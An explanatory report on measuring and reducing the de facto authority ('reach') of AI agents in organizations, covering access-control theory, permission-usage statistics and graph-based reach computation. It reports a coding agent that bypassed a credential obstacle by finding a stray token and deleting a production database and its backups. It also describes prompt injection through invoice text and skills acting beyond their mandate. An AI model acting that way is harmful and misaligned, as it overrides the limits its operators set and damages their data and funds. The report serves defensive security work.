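# Measuring and shrinking the de facto authority of AI agents inside organizations

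## What is an agent's de facto authority?

The de facto authority of an AI agent is everything the agent can bring about inside an organization, whether or not anyone meant to allow it. An agent here is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, for example to read mail, run commands or change records, so it needs access to the organization's systems. Access control, the field that deals with who may use what on a computer, has long had terms for the access that administrators write down. De facto authority, or reach for short, is usually larger than this written access, because other programs and other people act on what the agent produces.

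### How an agent comes to hold power

An agent needs a credential to use a company's systems, meaning a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of who is calling. The simplest arrangement is a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person and is commonly used for payroll software and nightly batch jobs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a conventional service account runs a stable program against known resources, whereas an agent built on a language model chooses its tools as it goes, and what it reads affects what it does next.

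An agent can also borrow a person's access, usually through OAuth, a standard under which a server issues a token that the agent presents on the user's behalf. The token carries one or more scopes, each a named bundle of operations. Scopes tend to be coarse. One with a name like email.send authorizes sending mail but, as Surapani and colleagues note, does not specify the recipient or the task.

Many agents use tools through a tool server, a program that lists operations and carries them out on request. The server may also have access of its own that the list does not show. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the Model Context Protocol, a common way for agents to discover and call these tools. Surapani and colleagues cite a count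 of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories for this protocol between November 2024 and February 2026.

The remaining route requires no one to decide anything. People leave keys and tokens in configuration files and old scripts, and an agent that can read files can read those too. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and volume-level backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. According to the founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch, searched unrelated files and found a token. Notebookcheck reported that the token had been created for managing web domains but could authorize any operation at the hosting company, Railway. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants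 to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, shows the command, which was a single web request with the token in its header. If Crane's account is right, the agent had power over production data that PocketOS never intended to give it.

In practice, an agent can act under its own identity, a user's delegated access or a mix of the two. In security guidance from July 2026, Microsoft describes teams that cannot tell which of these an agent is using. Microsoft also warns that access to mail, files, tickets and code may look low-risk in each integration but add up to more than anyone approved as a whole.

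### Permissions, roles and least privilege

Much of the vocabulary comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which defines a permission as "a particular form of allowed access". Permission to read a file is therefore separate from permission to write to it. More exactly, a permission is a recorded right to perform one kind of operation on one kind of resource. An agent's grant is the set of all the permissions it has, however it got them.

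Granting permissions person by person is costly in a large organization, and administrators make mistakes. In 1992 David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalized an alternative, role-based access control. Administrators attach permissions to a role, such as payroll clerk, and assign people to it, so everyone with the same function gets the same permissions. According to NIST's *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, the advantage is that a company can manage security at a level close to its own structure. The model became an American standard in 2004. By 2010 it covered most users in enterprises of 500 or more, according to an RTI International analysis that NIST cites.

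The principle of least privilege limits how many permissions a role should contain. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that a small set limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves investigators fewer programs to audit if someone misuses a privilege. An excess permission is one that a program holds but does not need for its assigned work.

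The principle of least privilege assumes that someone knows what the job requires. An engineer can find this out for a payroll program by reading the code. For agents, Booth and colleagues asked the industry an open question: how to establish least privilege when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Their draft drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and the NIST center behind the draft was still taking comments in November 2026.

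An invented case makes the terms concrete. A manufacturer runs an agent in its accounts department. Suppliers send invoices to a shared mailbox. The agent reads each invoice, finds the purchase order it belongs to, checks that prices and quantities agree, and drafts a payment. A manager approves the draft, and a payment program that runs every night sends the money. The agent has a service account with the accounts-payable clerk role, which the company designed years ago for its human clerks, and a delegated token for the mailbox. Its grant comes to five permissions:

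- read purchase orders
- create payment drafts
- edit supplier records
- read the invoice mailbox
- send mail

The matching work needs only the first, second and fourth permissions. The rights to edit supplier records and to send mail are excess permissions. The right to edit records came with the role, because human clerks keep addresses and phone numbers up to date, and the right to send mail came with the token.

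### What a program may do and what it can cause

A list of permissions shows what a user can access directly, but people usually want to know what the user could access by any means. Saltzer and Schroeder described this problem in 1975. To find out whether there is any way that a user, O'Hara, could access a certain file, one has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the record of who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that record, and so on. Their own approach covered only direct access, which they called perhaps its chief defect because they saw no conceptual reason to treat indirect access differently.

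*The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) distinguishes direct from indirect ways of getting information. In de jure acquisition, a user gets information by invoking direct authority within the system. In de facto acquisition, the user gets it without necessarily acquiring that authority, usually with someone's help. In the paper's example, two users, Baker and Charlie, each keep a private file and share a mailbox file. Baker has no right to read Charlie's file, but he can ask Charlie to copy its contents into the mailbox and, if Charlie complies, read them there. A third user, Abel, has the right to take over rights that Baker holds. Abel takes the right to read the mailbox and sees the copy too, though Charlie may have believed that only Baker would.

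Bishop and Snyder made this exact using the take-grant model, which represents a system as a graph. Its points are subjects (active parties, such as users) and objects (passive things, such as files). A labelled arrow from one point to another means that the first can read, write to, take rights from or grant rights to the second. They added four rules for de facto transfer, and in each, information passes from C to A through B.

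| Rule | Rights that already exist | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Post | A can read B; C can write to B | A and C |
| Pass | B can read C; B can write to A | B |
| Spy | A can read B; B can read C | A and B |
| Find | C can write to B; B can write to A | B and C |

The mailbox trick is called the post rule. The rules can also be chained together, and Bishop and Snyder proved when a chain works. If A has no direct right to read C, it can learn what C contains if and only if a path of read and write rights joins them, every step carries information towards A, and every step has an active party to do the reading or writing. Two passive objects in a row therefore break the path. A computer can test this condition in time proportional to the size of the graph.

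These paths require an active party, and an agent is one. If a company gives an agent read access to one file and write access to another, anyone who can read the second file may be able to learn what is in the first. The result describes only what is possible, since Baker gets nothing unless Charlie cooperates. The four rules also cover only who can come to read what, a limit the two authors acknowledged. The invoice agent's power to change things is more worrying.

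*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) adapted the distinction to effects of every kind. There, a program's permissions determine what it may do to the objects it can access directly, while its authority covers the effects it may cause, directly or through permitted interactions with other programs. If Alice may read the password file and sends Bob copies, Bob has the authority to read it but not the permission.

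Bob's authority therefore depends on the arrangement of permissions and on how Alice behaves. An analyst can estimate it from the permissions alone by assuming that every program will do whatever it is able to do. This gives a safe bound, but often one that is much too wide. Accounting for how some of the programs in between actually behave gives a tighter bound but takes more work.

Miller and Shapiro compared two Unix commands that copy one file's contents into another to show how far a program's authority can exceed what it needs. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives `cp` two file names. Because these could name any files, `cp` has to be able to open every file that its user can. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens the two files first and passes `cat` only those two connections, which are all it needs. Ordinary Unix systems still run `cat` with the user's full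 authority. Like `cp`, an agent that has a token for a whole mailbox and an instruction to deal with one invoice can access more than its task requires.

They also noticed that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle can mean either least permission or least authority, and saw "an enormous difference between the two". Someone who trims a permission list reduces permission, but the potential damage depends on authority.

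The invoice agent's permission list has five lines. Its footprint, all the operations those lines directly let it call, is much longer, because "edit supplier records" covers every field of every supplier, including the bank account number, and "send mail" covers any recipient and any attachment. No operation in the footprint pays anyone. But the nightly program sends each approved payment to whatever account the supplier's record shows at that moment, so if the agent changes the number after the manager approves the draft, the money goes to the new account. The manager may also approve a draft because the agent noted that the invoice matches, and a supplier may act on a message because it came from the company's own address. The agent's reach therefore includes moving the company's money to any account. Computing the full reach is a separate problem, but Miller and Shapiro's second kind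 of estimate already suggests one remedy. The company could rewrite the payment program to hold any payment whose bank details changed in the past week, which would shrink the agent's reach without changing its permissions or footprint.

### The confused deputy

Reach also raises the question of who gets to direct it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case, from the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write files in its home directory so that it could record statistics on how people used the programming language. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The company's billing file was in the same home directory, and one user learned its name and gave it as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output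 overwrote the billing information.

No check had failed. The system would have refused the write under the user's authority alone, but the compiler ran with both the user's authority and its own, and it could not specify which one a given write relied on. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use a capability, a single token that both identifies a file and authorizes its use. As with `cat`, the user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would keep a separate one for its statistics.

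Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, as a variant of the same failure. Suppose an invoice includes a line asking the recipient to update the supplier's bank details. Whoever wrote it has no account in the manufacturer's systems, but the agent reading it has one, with the right to edit supplier records. Hardy's compiler received the file name as a distinct input, which a programmer could single out and tie to the user's authority. An agent receives its employer's instructions and the supplier's text as one stream of language, so the two are harder to separate. It is therefore risky to rely on the agent's good behavior when estimating its reach, even where one can rely on the payment program's. Surapani and colleagues similarly assume that language models are unreliable rather than malicious, and they want a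 model's output to be an input to the authorization decision, never the decision itself.

### Permissions that lie dormant

An employee can hold an excess permission for years without using it, perhaps because she doesn't know she has it or knows she would have to explain why she used it. Saltzer and Schroeder listed ignorance, along with contracts and barbed wire fences, as mechanisms outside a protection system that can do part of its work.

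Not knowing about a permission probably limits an agent less than it limits a person. An agent's tool definitions list what it can call, and it can search a directory for credentials in moments. Outsiders can also steer it with text. Speed may matter too. Silverlock argues in *The Agent Access Model* that an agent with a database connection and internet access can copy a table out before controls designed for human speed react. The argument comes from a vendor, Cloudflare, and is presented without measurements. The PocketOS deletion fits the pattern, though. The agent met an obstacle, looked for a way around it, found a token created for another purpose, and finished in nine seconds.

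Amazon has taken the opposite view of a similar incident. According to TechTarget, the Financial Times cited an anonymous source who said that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" before an outage in December 2025. Amazon replied that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, which it called "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue" in a statement to The Stack. It also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, according to The Decoder. Amazon has an obvious interest in that explanation, but its point is fair, because a person with the same role could have done the same damage. An agent also lacks some of the motives a person might have for misusing access, such as a grudge against an employer or debts to pay off.

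Dormant permissions may matter more when an agent holds them than when an employee does. The hypothesis is that, given the same excess permissions and comparable work, an agent will use them more often than an employee would, or do more harm when it does. Incident reports cannot test this, because nobody reports the agents that found a stray token and left it alone. A proper test would give agents known excess permissions and a task that does not require them, then count how often they use them anyway, preferably alongside the same count for people. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to the agents' side of this comparison.

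## How much more authority do organizations grant than is used?

In most published counts, people and programs use less than 5% of the permissions they hold. Most of these counts come from companies that sell permission-management software, and their data covers employees and conventional programs much better than agents. The figures still matter for agents, because an agent that borrows an employee's access or takes over an existing role also gets the unused permissions that come with it.

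### Counts of permissions in use

A usage count is the number of permissions someone used during a set period divided by the number they held. Microsoft published well-known counts for the cloud in its *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* and *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report*. In March 2026 the security companies Oso and Cyera released a count for business applications in Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*.

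| Publisher | Whose permissions | Observation window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2021 | Cloud identities at more than 150 organizations | Not stated | Over 90% of identities used less than 5% |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Cloud identities in more than 500 risk assessments | Not stated | 1% used |
| Microsoft, 2024 | 209 million cloud identities | Not stated (data from 2023) | 2% of "51,000 permissions" used |
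| Oso and Cyera, 2026 | 2.4 million workers with 3.6 billion application permissions | 90 days | 4% used |

Microsoft's identities include programs as well as people. The apparent fall and slight recovery in usage across its three results shouldn't be read as a trend, because the results have different bases. The 2021 result is the share of identities below a threshold, while the 2023 result is a single percentage for all identities. In 2024 Microsoft referred to "the 51,000 permissions granted to those identities", but 209 million identities almost certainly have more than 51,000 permissions between them. The number is probably a count of the different kinds of permission that cloud providers define, which Microsoft had put at over 40,000 in 2023.

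Unused accounts also pull the averages down. In 2023 Microsoft found that over 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days. Such accounts are a risk if someone steals their credentials, but they are little evidence of how much unused authority active accounts have.

Oso counts a permission, such as the right to edit sales opportunities, as used if the worker exercises it at least once in 90 days. In Oso's example, a sales manager who holds eight permissions, views 15 opportunities and edits three has used two of the eight, or 25%. This definition is generous, so 4% looks very low. Oso also found that workers had opened 9% of the sensitive records they could reach.

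According to Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), only 4 in 100 workers take any action in most applications over 90 days, and those who do use 17% of the permissions available to them. Multiplying these figures suggests that about 0.7% of permissions are used, well below the 4% implied by the headline figure. A few applications that nearly everybody uses could account for the difference, but neither company explains it. The 17% is arguably the better guide for agents, since an agent will usually borrow access from someone who works in the application. It would then inherit about five unused permissions for every one that person uses, compared with 24 under the headline figure.

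Both companies have a product to sell. Oso's chief executive, Graham Neray, wrote in *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are* that he had told his team he would shave his head if he was wrong about users having far more access than they use. Oso acknowledges that its data comes from companies that already pay for tools to manage access. The gap between access granted and access used could well be larger at companies that don't.

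Even estimates of how many permissions a typical account holds vary widely. Oso's totals work out to 1,500 per worker, while Veza (2025), an identity-security vendor, reported an average of 96,000 per identity. That is more than the total number of permission types in Microsoft's 2024 figure, so Veza must be counting something finer, perhaps each permission on each separate file or database. Veza also reported that 0.01% of non-human identities control 80% of all cloud permissions, so an average may not represent an ordinary account.

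### Wildcards

Administrators rarely list thousands of permissions one by one. They often use a wildcard, a pattern that matches many permissions at once. In Amazon's cloud, the single entry `s3:*` grants all 106 actions on the storage service S3 (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026, *Permissions on the Loose*). A program that has this entry and only reads files uses less than 1% of its permissions. If the administrator had listed ten actions instead, the same program would use 10%.

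Super admins, who have every permission on every resource, are the extreme case. They made up more than half of all identities in Microsoft's 2023 data. Because there are over 40,000 kinds of permission, a super admin would have to perform more than 400 different operations to use even 1% of them. The percentage used also falls whenever a cloud provider adds new permissions, even though nobody has granted anything.

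The excess authority is real, since someone with `s3:*` can delete stored files. But the percentage depends heavily on how finely the provider divides its operations, so it is a poor measure of how much harm an account could do.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta analyzed source code instead of usage logs. They studied 789 open-source applications written for AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs small pieces of code, called functions, on demand. Their program finds every call to a cloud service in a function's source code, looks up which permissions each call needs, and compares these with the permissions the developer granted. The method needs no observation window because it counts a call even if the call runs only once a year.

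On average, the applications had 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55, but only 47.7% had any excess permissions. The high average comes largely from wildcards. Applications that used them had an overprivilege ratio 274 times as high as those that didn't. The applications came from public code repositories, so a company's internal software may look different.

A small excess can matter as much as a large one. In one task-management application, five functions share a policy with six permissions on a database table, though each function needs only one. The excess of five permissions per function is far below the average, but it lets the function that lists tasks also delete them. Across the whole sample, sharing policies made overprivilege much worse. The overprivilege ratio was 95.94 where all of an application's functions shared one policy and 3.60 where each had its own. A company that runs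 several agents on one service account may well have the same problem.

### Unused permissions that someone needs

Cyera claims that a company can revoke unused access "without anyone noticing". This would be true if nobody needed that access, but the company can't establish that from usage counts. It would have to revoke the access and wait to see whether anyone needed it.

Some permissions look unused because the duties that require them are rare. If a task comes up on one day a year, such as closing the year's books, a 90-day window has about a 25% chance of including it, so the permission for it will look unused about three times out of four. A company hopes not to use its permission to restore a database from backup for years. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, mention employees who stand in for colleagues on leave, and training or tests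 that require temporary access. Tools that build a policy from logged activity can also miss rare duties. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) recommends Amazon's tool for this but warns that the generated policy "might be too strict".

Experts who judge excess by need instead of use give a much lower number. Baumer and colleagues asked ten specialists in identity and access management what share of authorizations in medium and large organizations is excessive. The mean answer was 22.8%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. All ten worked in Germany, and the researchers found them through personal and professional contacts. Their answers are informed guesses about organizations in general and were not checked against an audit. Reviewers inside companies revoke far less, just 1.2% of authorizations in a case that Baumer and colleagues cite.

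The specialists were probably thinking of larger units than Oso was, so subtracting their 22.8% from Oso's 96% doesn't show that most unused permissions have a good reason to exist. Suppose an employee has four roles with 100 permissions each. She needs three of the roles, and in a typical quarter she uses 16 permissions across them. Oso would report that she uses 4% of her permissions. A specialist would report that one role in four, or 25%, is excessive. Both would be right, but neither figure would show how many of the other 284 permissions in her three roles she will ever need.

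Usage may be a better measure of how much authority an agent needs than of how much an employee needs. An agent that only matches invoices does not stand in for an absent colleague, and a company can grant it another permission when a rare task comes up. But an agent may do the same job differently each time, so logs of past runs can miss a permission that the next run will need.

### What agents' tools ask for

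Few usage counts separate agents from other programs, so the better evidence concerns the tools that agents call. In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined tool servers that connect agents to databases through the Model Context Protocol. From 10,862 public server records, they identified 272 servers that use standard SQL databases and obtained the code of 254. For each, they compared the database access requested in the setup instructions with the operations in the code, sorting both into three levels: reading, changing data and administration.

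The instructions for 207 of the 254 servers (81.5%) specify a higher access level than the code needs. Instructions for 47 servers explicitly call for root access, superuser status or all privileges, though 31 of those servers only read and insert data. One server's instructions recommend a superuser account to read three tables of metadata. These figures count servers with some excess, so a single wildcard cannot inflate them the way it inflates an average.

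The 81.5% could still be too high, because some database servers let the model write its own queries at runtime, and Ma and colleagues could not see those queries. Such servers may need more access than is apparent from their code. The figure could also be too low, because with only three levels, a server that needs one table but can read the whole database counts as having no excess. It also describes the access requested in the instructions. A careful administrator can grant less, and nobody has counted how many do.

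*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from an overlapping team, is broader but less informative about excess authority. The team downloaded the code of 2,562 servers from a public directory and searched it for calls to four groups of sensitive functions. It found network functions in 1,438 servers (56%), system functions such as starting another program in 1,237 (48%), file functions in 613 (24%) and low-level memory functions in 25 (1%). Because these servers often run directly on a user's computer with little isolation, the numbers give some idea of what an agent might be able to access through its tools. They do not show how much of that access is unnecessary, since a server that fetches web pages, for example, has to use the network.

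Li and colleagues' conclusion that less popular servers are often disproportionately risky looks wrong. They base it on 1,837 sensitive calls attributed to servers with at most ten GitHub stars. But the totals in that breakdown add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers in the study, so 1,837 must be the number of servers with so few stars. System functions appear in 45% of those servers, compared with 91% of servers with between 1,001 and 10,000 stars, possibly because popular projects contain more code.

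### Consent to office apps

Agents that work with a company's mail and files often get access the same way other office software does. An administrator consents to a list of OAuth permissions that the app's developer has chosen. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) examines these lists for third-party apps in Microsoft 365, which includes mail, calendars, files and chat. Some of the apps are AI products, such as meeting assistants, and about 20% of these request more than ten permissions.

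Microsoft's marketplace offered 8,232 apps, but it generally shows an app's permissions only after installation, so the researchers wrote a program to install apps in a test organization. They added data from two app stores and their own university. This gave them 1,069 apps with both a usable description and a list of 1 to 32 permissions.

They then sorted the apps into 24 topics by description and ran three anomaly-detection algorithms within each topic to find apps whose permissions differed from those of similar apps. All three algorithms flagged 139 apps, or 13%. One of these apps, the desk-booking tool Officely, requests permission to delete chat messages across the entire organization. Vacation Tracker, which manages paid leave, requests permission to change every user's calendar.

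The method flags apps whose permissions are unusual for their topic, so the 13% doesn't estimate how many apps request too much. If most apps in a topic overreach in the same way, none of them stands out. Two notification tools that request permission to read Teams conversations ranked among the least unusual because many other notification tools request it too. The method can also flag an app for having unusually narrow permissions, as it did with one whose permissions were limited to a single team. Longo and colleagues inspected eight flagged apps by hand and state that six had permissions that looked excessive or hard to justify, but their descriptions of the individual apps support that judgment for only four. Of the others, one requests too little access, two request only narrow permissions, and one requests broad access that fits its purpose.

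Some excess is not the developer's choice. The mind-mapping app Mindomo needs to save its maps, and to do so it requests permission that covers all files in the organization. Counting permissions would also not show how powerful that request is, because permission to read one's own profile counts the same as permission to change how every employee logs in.

Permissions that an agent does use can also be excessive. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that equip an agent for a new task. Of 68,312 skills, 6,590 (9.6%) took actions that the user's request did not authorize or the task did not need. One skill that charts a person's working hours also sent the chart to an outside Telegram account. A usage log would show both this and the PocketOS deletion as permissions in use.

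### Surveys of agent permissions

Surveys cover agents directly, but respondents often can't know how much access their agents have or use. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, with commentary from a vice president of the security vendor Illumio. Seventy percent of respondents said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Managers can reasonably be expected to know this, because it is company policy.

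In the same survey, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, so at least 35% claimed visibility without being able to audit every action. Three in four organizations reported an AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year, and those with poor records may have missed some.

Oso cites a survey by CyberArk, which sells software for controlling privileged accounts, that found 45% of enterprises apply the same privileged access controls to agents as to people. Oso treats this as a sign that agents will inherit permissions that people hold but don't use. But a company could apply the same controls to both and still grant its agents far fewer permissions.

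Data from running systems is more useful here, even when a vendor collects it. The security company Tenable (2026) found through its own cloud product that 18% of organizations have overprivileged roles that Amazon's AI services can assume, though the services may never have used them.

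## How can an agent's reach be computed before it is deployed?

An organization can compute an agent's reach by mapping everything the agent can use or influence and then following the connections. In outline:

1. List the identities, credentials and tools the agent will have.
2. Draw a graph that connects them to the programs, records and people they affect.
3. Collect everything the agent can get to through the graph.
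4. Subtract what the task needs.

The remainder is the agent's excess reach. Usage counts can't supply this figure before deployment, because a new agent has no usage to count.

### Building the graph

The inventory has to cover more than the agent's tools. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists credentials, file permissions, network routes, tool endpoints, delegated tokens and services that will act on the agent's behalf. It warns that a list of the tools named in the agent's prompt misses authority that comes from the environment. Before deployment, a company can search every file the agent will be able to read for stray tokens, like the one the PocketOS agent reportedly found. It should then record everything each token can do.

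Three kinds of connection cover most cases:

- "Can use" connects an agent to an operation it can call, or a program to a credential it carries.
- "Can change" connects an agent to a script, setting or permission record. Anyone who can change a script can do whatever the script can do.
- "Acts on output from" connects a program or person to the agent whose messages, tickets or files they act on. The search follows this connection in reverse, from the agent to whoever acts.

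The search starts with the agent's footprint, repeatedly adds everything one connection away from what it has collected, and stops when a round adds nothing new. It follows each connection only once, so even a large company's graph is quick to search. If R is the set of everything collected and N is the set of operations the task needs, the excess reach is everything in R that is not in N. Security researchers often call R the "blast radius", which *SoK* (2025), a survey of authorization for agents, describes as all the resources that a user or program can access within a permission graph.

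### The invoice agent in numbers

Suppose the manufacturer gives its invoice agent two more accounts before deployment. One is on the ticket system, so the agent can report invoices that don't match. The other is on the server where the company's programmers run build jobs, which assemble and install software automatically. The agent has the second account only because an administrator copied the setup of an older script.

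The agent's footprint is now 12 kinds of operation. It needs seven of them: reading mail, attachments, purchase orders, delivery notes and supplier records; creating payment drafts; and opening tickets. It does not need to edit suppliers' contact details, edit their bank details, send mail, close tickets or start build jobs.

A review of the permission list would find only these five unneeded operations. The graph adds two connections. Every build job carries a credential for 25 other operations, such as restarting servers and changing database tables. The nightly payments program reads the tickets and carries out any of six operations they request, such as releasing a held payment or reissuing a failed one. None of these 31 operations is in the footprint, and none leads to further operations. The agent's reach is therefore 12 + 25 + 6 = 43, and its excess reach is 43 − 7 = 36. This assumes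 that whoever starts a build job can choose what the job does with its credential.

| Change | Footprint | Reach | Excess reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 43 | 36 |
| Remove the right to start build jobs | 11 | 17 | 10 |
| Remove the other four unneeded operations | 8 | 39 | 32 |
| Remove all five unneeded operations | 7 | 13 | 6 |
| Remove all five and stop the payments program from acting on the agent's tickets | 7 | 7 | 0 |

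Removing the right to start build jobs shortens the permission list by only one line but cuts the reach by 60%. An administrator who instead removed the other four operations would shorten the list by a third but leave 39 of the 43 operations within reach.

Removing all five leaves the agent with exactly the permissions its task needs, so it would pass an ordinary least-privilege check. It could still cause payments to be released, and the company can't prevent this by cutting permissions because the agent has to open tickets. The company would have to change the payments program, perhaps to require a person to confirm any request the agent made. The count also treats restarting a server and releasing a payment as equal, so it ranks grants of different kinds poorly.

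The company needs to repeat the search each time it removes a permission, because an agent can have the same access by more than one route. *ResidualAuth* (2026) gives a minimal example with two systems. In the first, an owner grants access to both A and B. In the second, A also grants access to B. The same parties have access in both systems, but if the owner revokes the grant to B, B loses access in the first system and keeps it through A in the second.

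### Effects that need two things at once

An ordinary graph poorly represents effects that require several conditions at once. In the original invoice process, money leaves the company only if the agent drafts a payment and the manager approves it. The graph would overstate the agent's reach if it had an arrow straight from the draft to the payment, and understate it if it had no arrow.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, uses a directed hypergraph, in which one connection can start from several points and takes effect only when all of them are present. The search works as before, except that it adds an operation only once it has collected everything the operation requires, and it still takes time roughly proportional to the size of the graph. Under the resulting test, as stated in *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), a set of capabilities A is safe when cl(A), everything that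 follows from A, has nothing in common with F, the set of forbidden capabilities. Any subset of a safe set is also safe, so within this model, removing a permission can't create a new danger.

Combining agents can give them reach that none of them has alone. In an ordinary graph, two agents together can reach only what one or the other could reach alone, so two safe agents stay safe as a pair. Spera proved that this fails when a connection can require several conditions at once. For example, if one agent can draft payments and another can approve them, neither can pay anyone alone, but together they can. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied this kind of combination for decades. Still, a company that checks its agents one at a time would miss the problem.

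Spera examined 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks and found joint conditions in 42.6% of the sequences. The benchmarks contain ordinary tasks, so this figure shows that tools often depend on one another, but it doesn't show how often such a combination lets agents do something forbidden.

### Why no method works for every system

Reach is easy to compute from a finished graph because the graph does not change during the search. The problem is harder when permissions can change. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, modeled such systems as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might act on, and a list of rights in each cell. A command checks whether certain rights are in the table and, if they are, adds or removes rights or creates new users and objects. The safety question is whether any sequence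 of commands could give a user or program a particular right that it lacks now.

Harrison and his colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. The proof, which Rothstein (2005) outlines in *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result*, uses a protection system to simulate a Turing machine, an idealized computer with an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a user, and the symbol on it becomes a right that this user has over itself. Another right marks the machine's position and current state. Each of the machine's instructions becomes a command that changes these rights, adding a new user when the machine needs more tape. One particular right appears in the table if and only if the machine halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every machine, whether it will halt, so no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system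 either.

The theorem rules out only a method that works for every system, so it doesn't prevent an organization from analyzing its own. Harrison and his colleagues found that an algorithm can decide some restricted cases, such as systems where each command makes a single change. But according to *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025), natural versions of the question range from NP-complete (decidable, but with no known method that is always fast) to undecidable, and Tripunitara and Li later had to correct errors in widely circulated proofs.

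The take-grant model avoids the difficulty by fixing its rules in advance. Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented it in 1976 and showed that an algorithm can decide safety in time proportional to the size of the system, as O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* recounts. Bishop and Snyder later extended the model to de facto transfer. Users in this model can create new objects too, but rights always spread by the same few rules. Whether someone can obtain a right therefore depends on whether a suitable path of take and grant arrows leads to a holder of that right, and a computer can search for that path. But a company can't add its own rules, such as one that allows a payment only after two people approve it.

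Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, proved a similar result for agents that can run code. Their example is an agent that runs a harmless program, waits for it to finish, and then runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent will do harm requires knowing whether the harmless program ever finishes, which is Turing's problem again. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can answer the question, but the problem is then PSPACE-complete, so the time that every known method needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

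Their proof concerns what an agent will do, whereas reach concerns what it could do. A reach calculation assumes that the agent might call any operation available to it, so it doesn't need to predict which ones the agent will call. The resulting estimate may be much too wide, as Miller and Shapiro warned. The proof also applies only to an agent that can run programs of its own choosing. Eleven of the invoice agent's 12 operations don't allow this, but starting a build job may, which is another reason to remove that operation. Even where an agent needs to run arbitrary code, a company can limit the agent's reach by restricting the credentials and network connections available to that code.

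### Permissions that combine across agents

When one agent delegates part of a task to another, it often passes on its full authority. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent asked only to summarize documents, which should not inherit the right to change them. Agents can also affect one another without delegation, because one may read what another writes.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) builds a graph of which agents can influence which others. One agent can influence another if it can write to something that the other reads, or if the two can message each other directly. An agent's "effective autonomy" is all of its own actions plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through intermediaries. This is deliberately a worst case, since an agent that reads a queue won't necessarily follow the instructions in it.

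Parisel then searches the graph for combinations that a review of individual permissions could miss:

- An agent can influence another agent and also approve that agent's access.
- An agent can influence whichever agent approves its own access.
- An agent can influence another, and the actions within their reach span two areas that the company wants to keep apart.

Parisel adds one agent's influence on another to the graph only if it spans a distance of at least θ, a threshold that the company chooses. To measure distance, Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree, like an organization chart. The distance between two actions depends on the lowest branch that contains both of the resources they use. If this branch is at depth D, the distance is F × 2^−(2D+1), where F is a weight between 1 and 2 for how sensitive the resources are. Actions on the same resource have a distance of zero.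 For agents that share a resource, Parisel takes the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. For agents that can message each other, it takes the greatest distance across all of their actions.

Parisel tried the method only on an invented company with ten agents. The method flagged two pairs in which each agent stayed within its individual limit but the pair had one of the dangerous approval arrangements.

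The same example has a weakness that Parisel does not discuss. Its threshold is 0.21875, the distance between highly sensitive resources in finance and engineering. Two such resources in different parts of finance are at most 0.055 apart. If an invoice agent wrote tickets for a payments agent, and both worked only with finance records, the graph would omit the connection even though it leads directly to the company's money. Lowering the threshold, θ, to zero would include every such connection but give the company more connections to review. Parisel does acknowledge that reading a record and deleting it count as zero distance apart.

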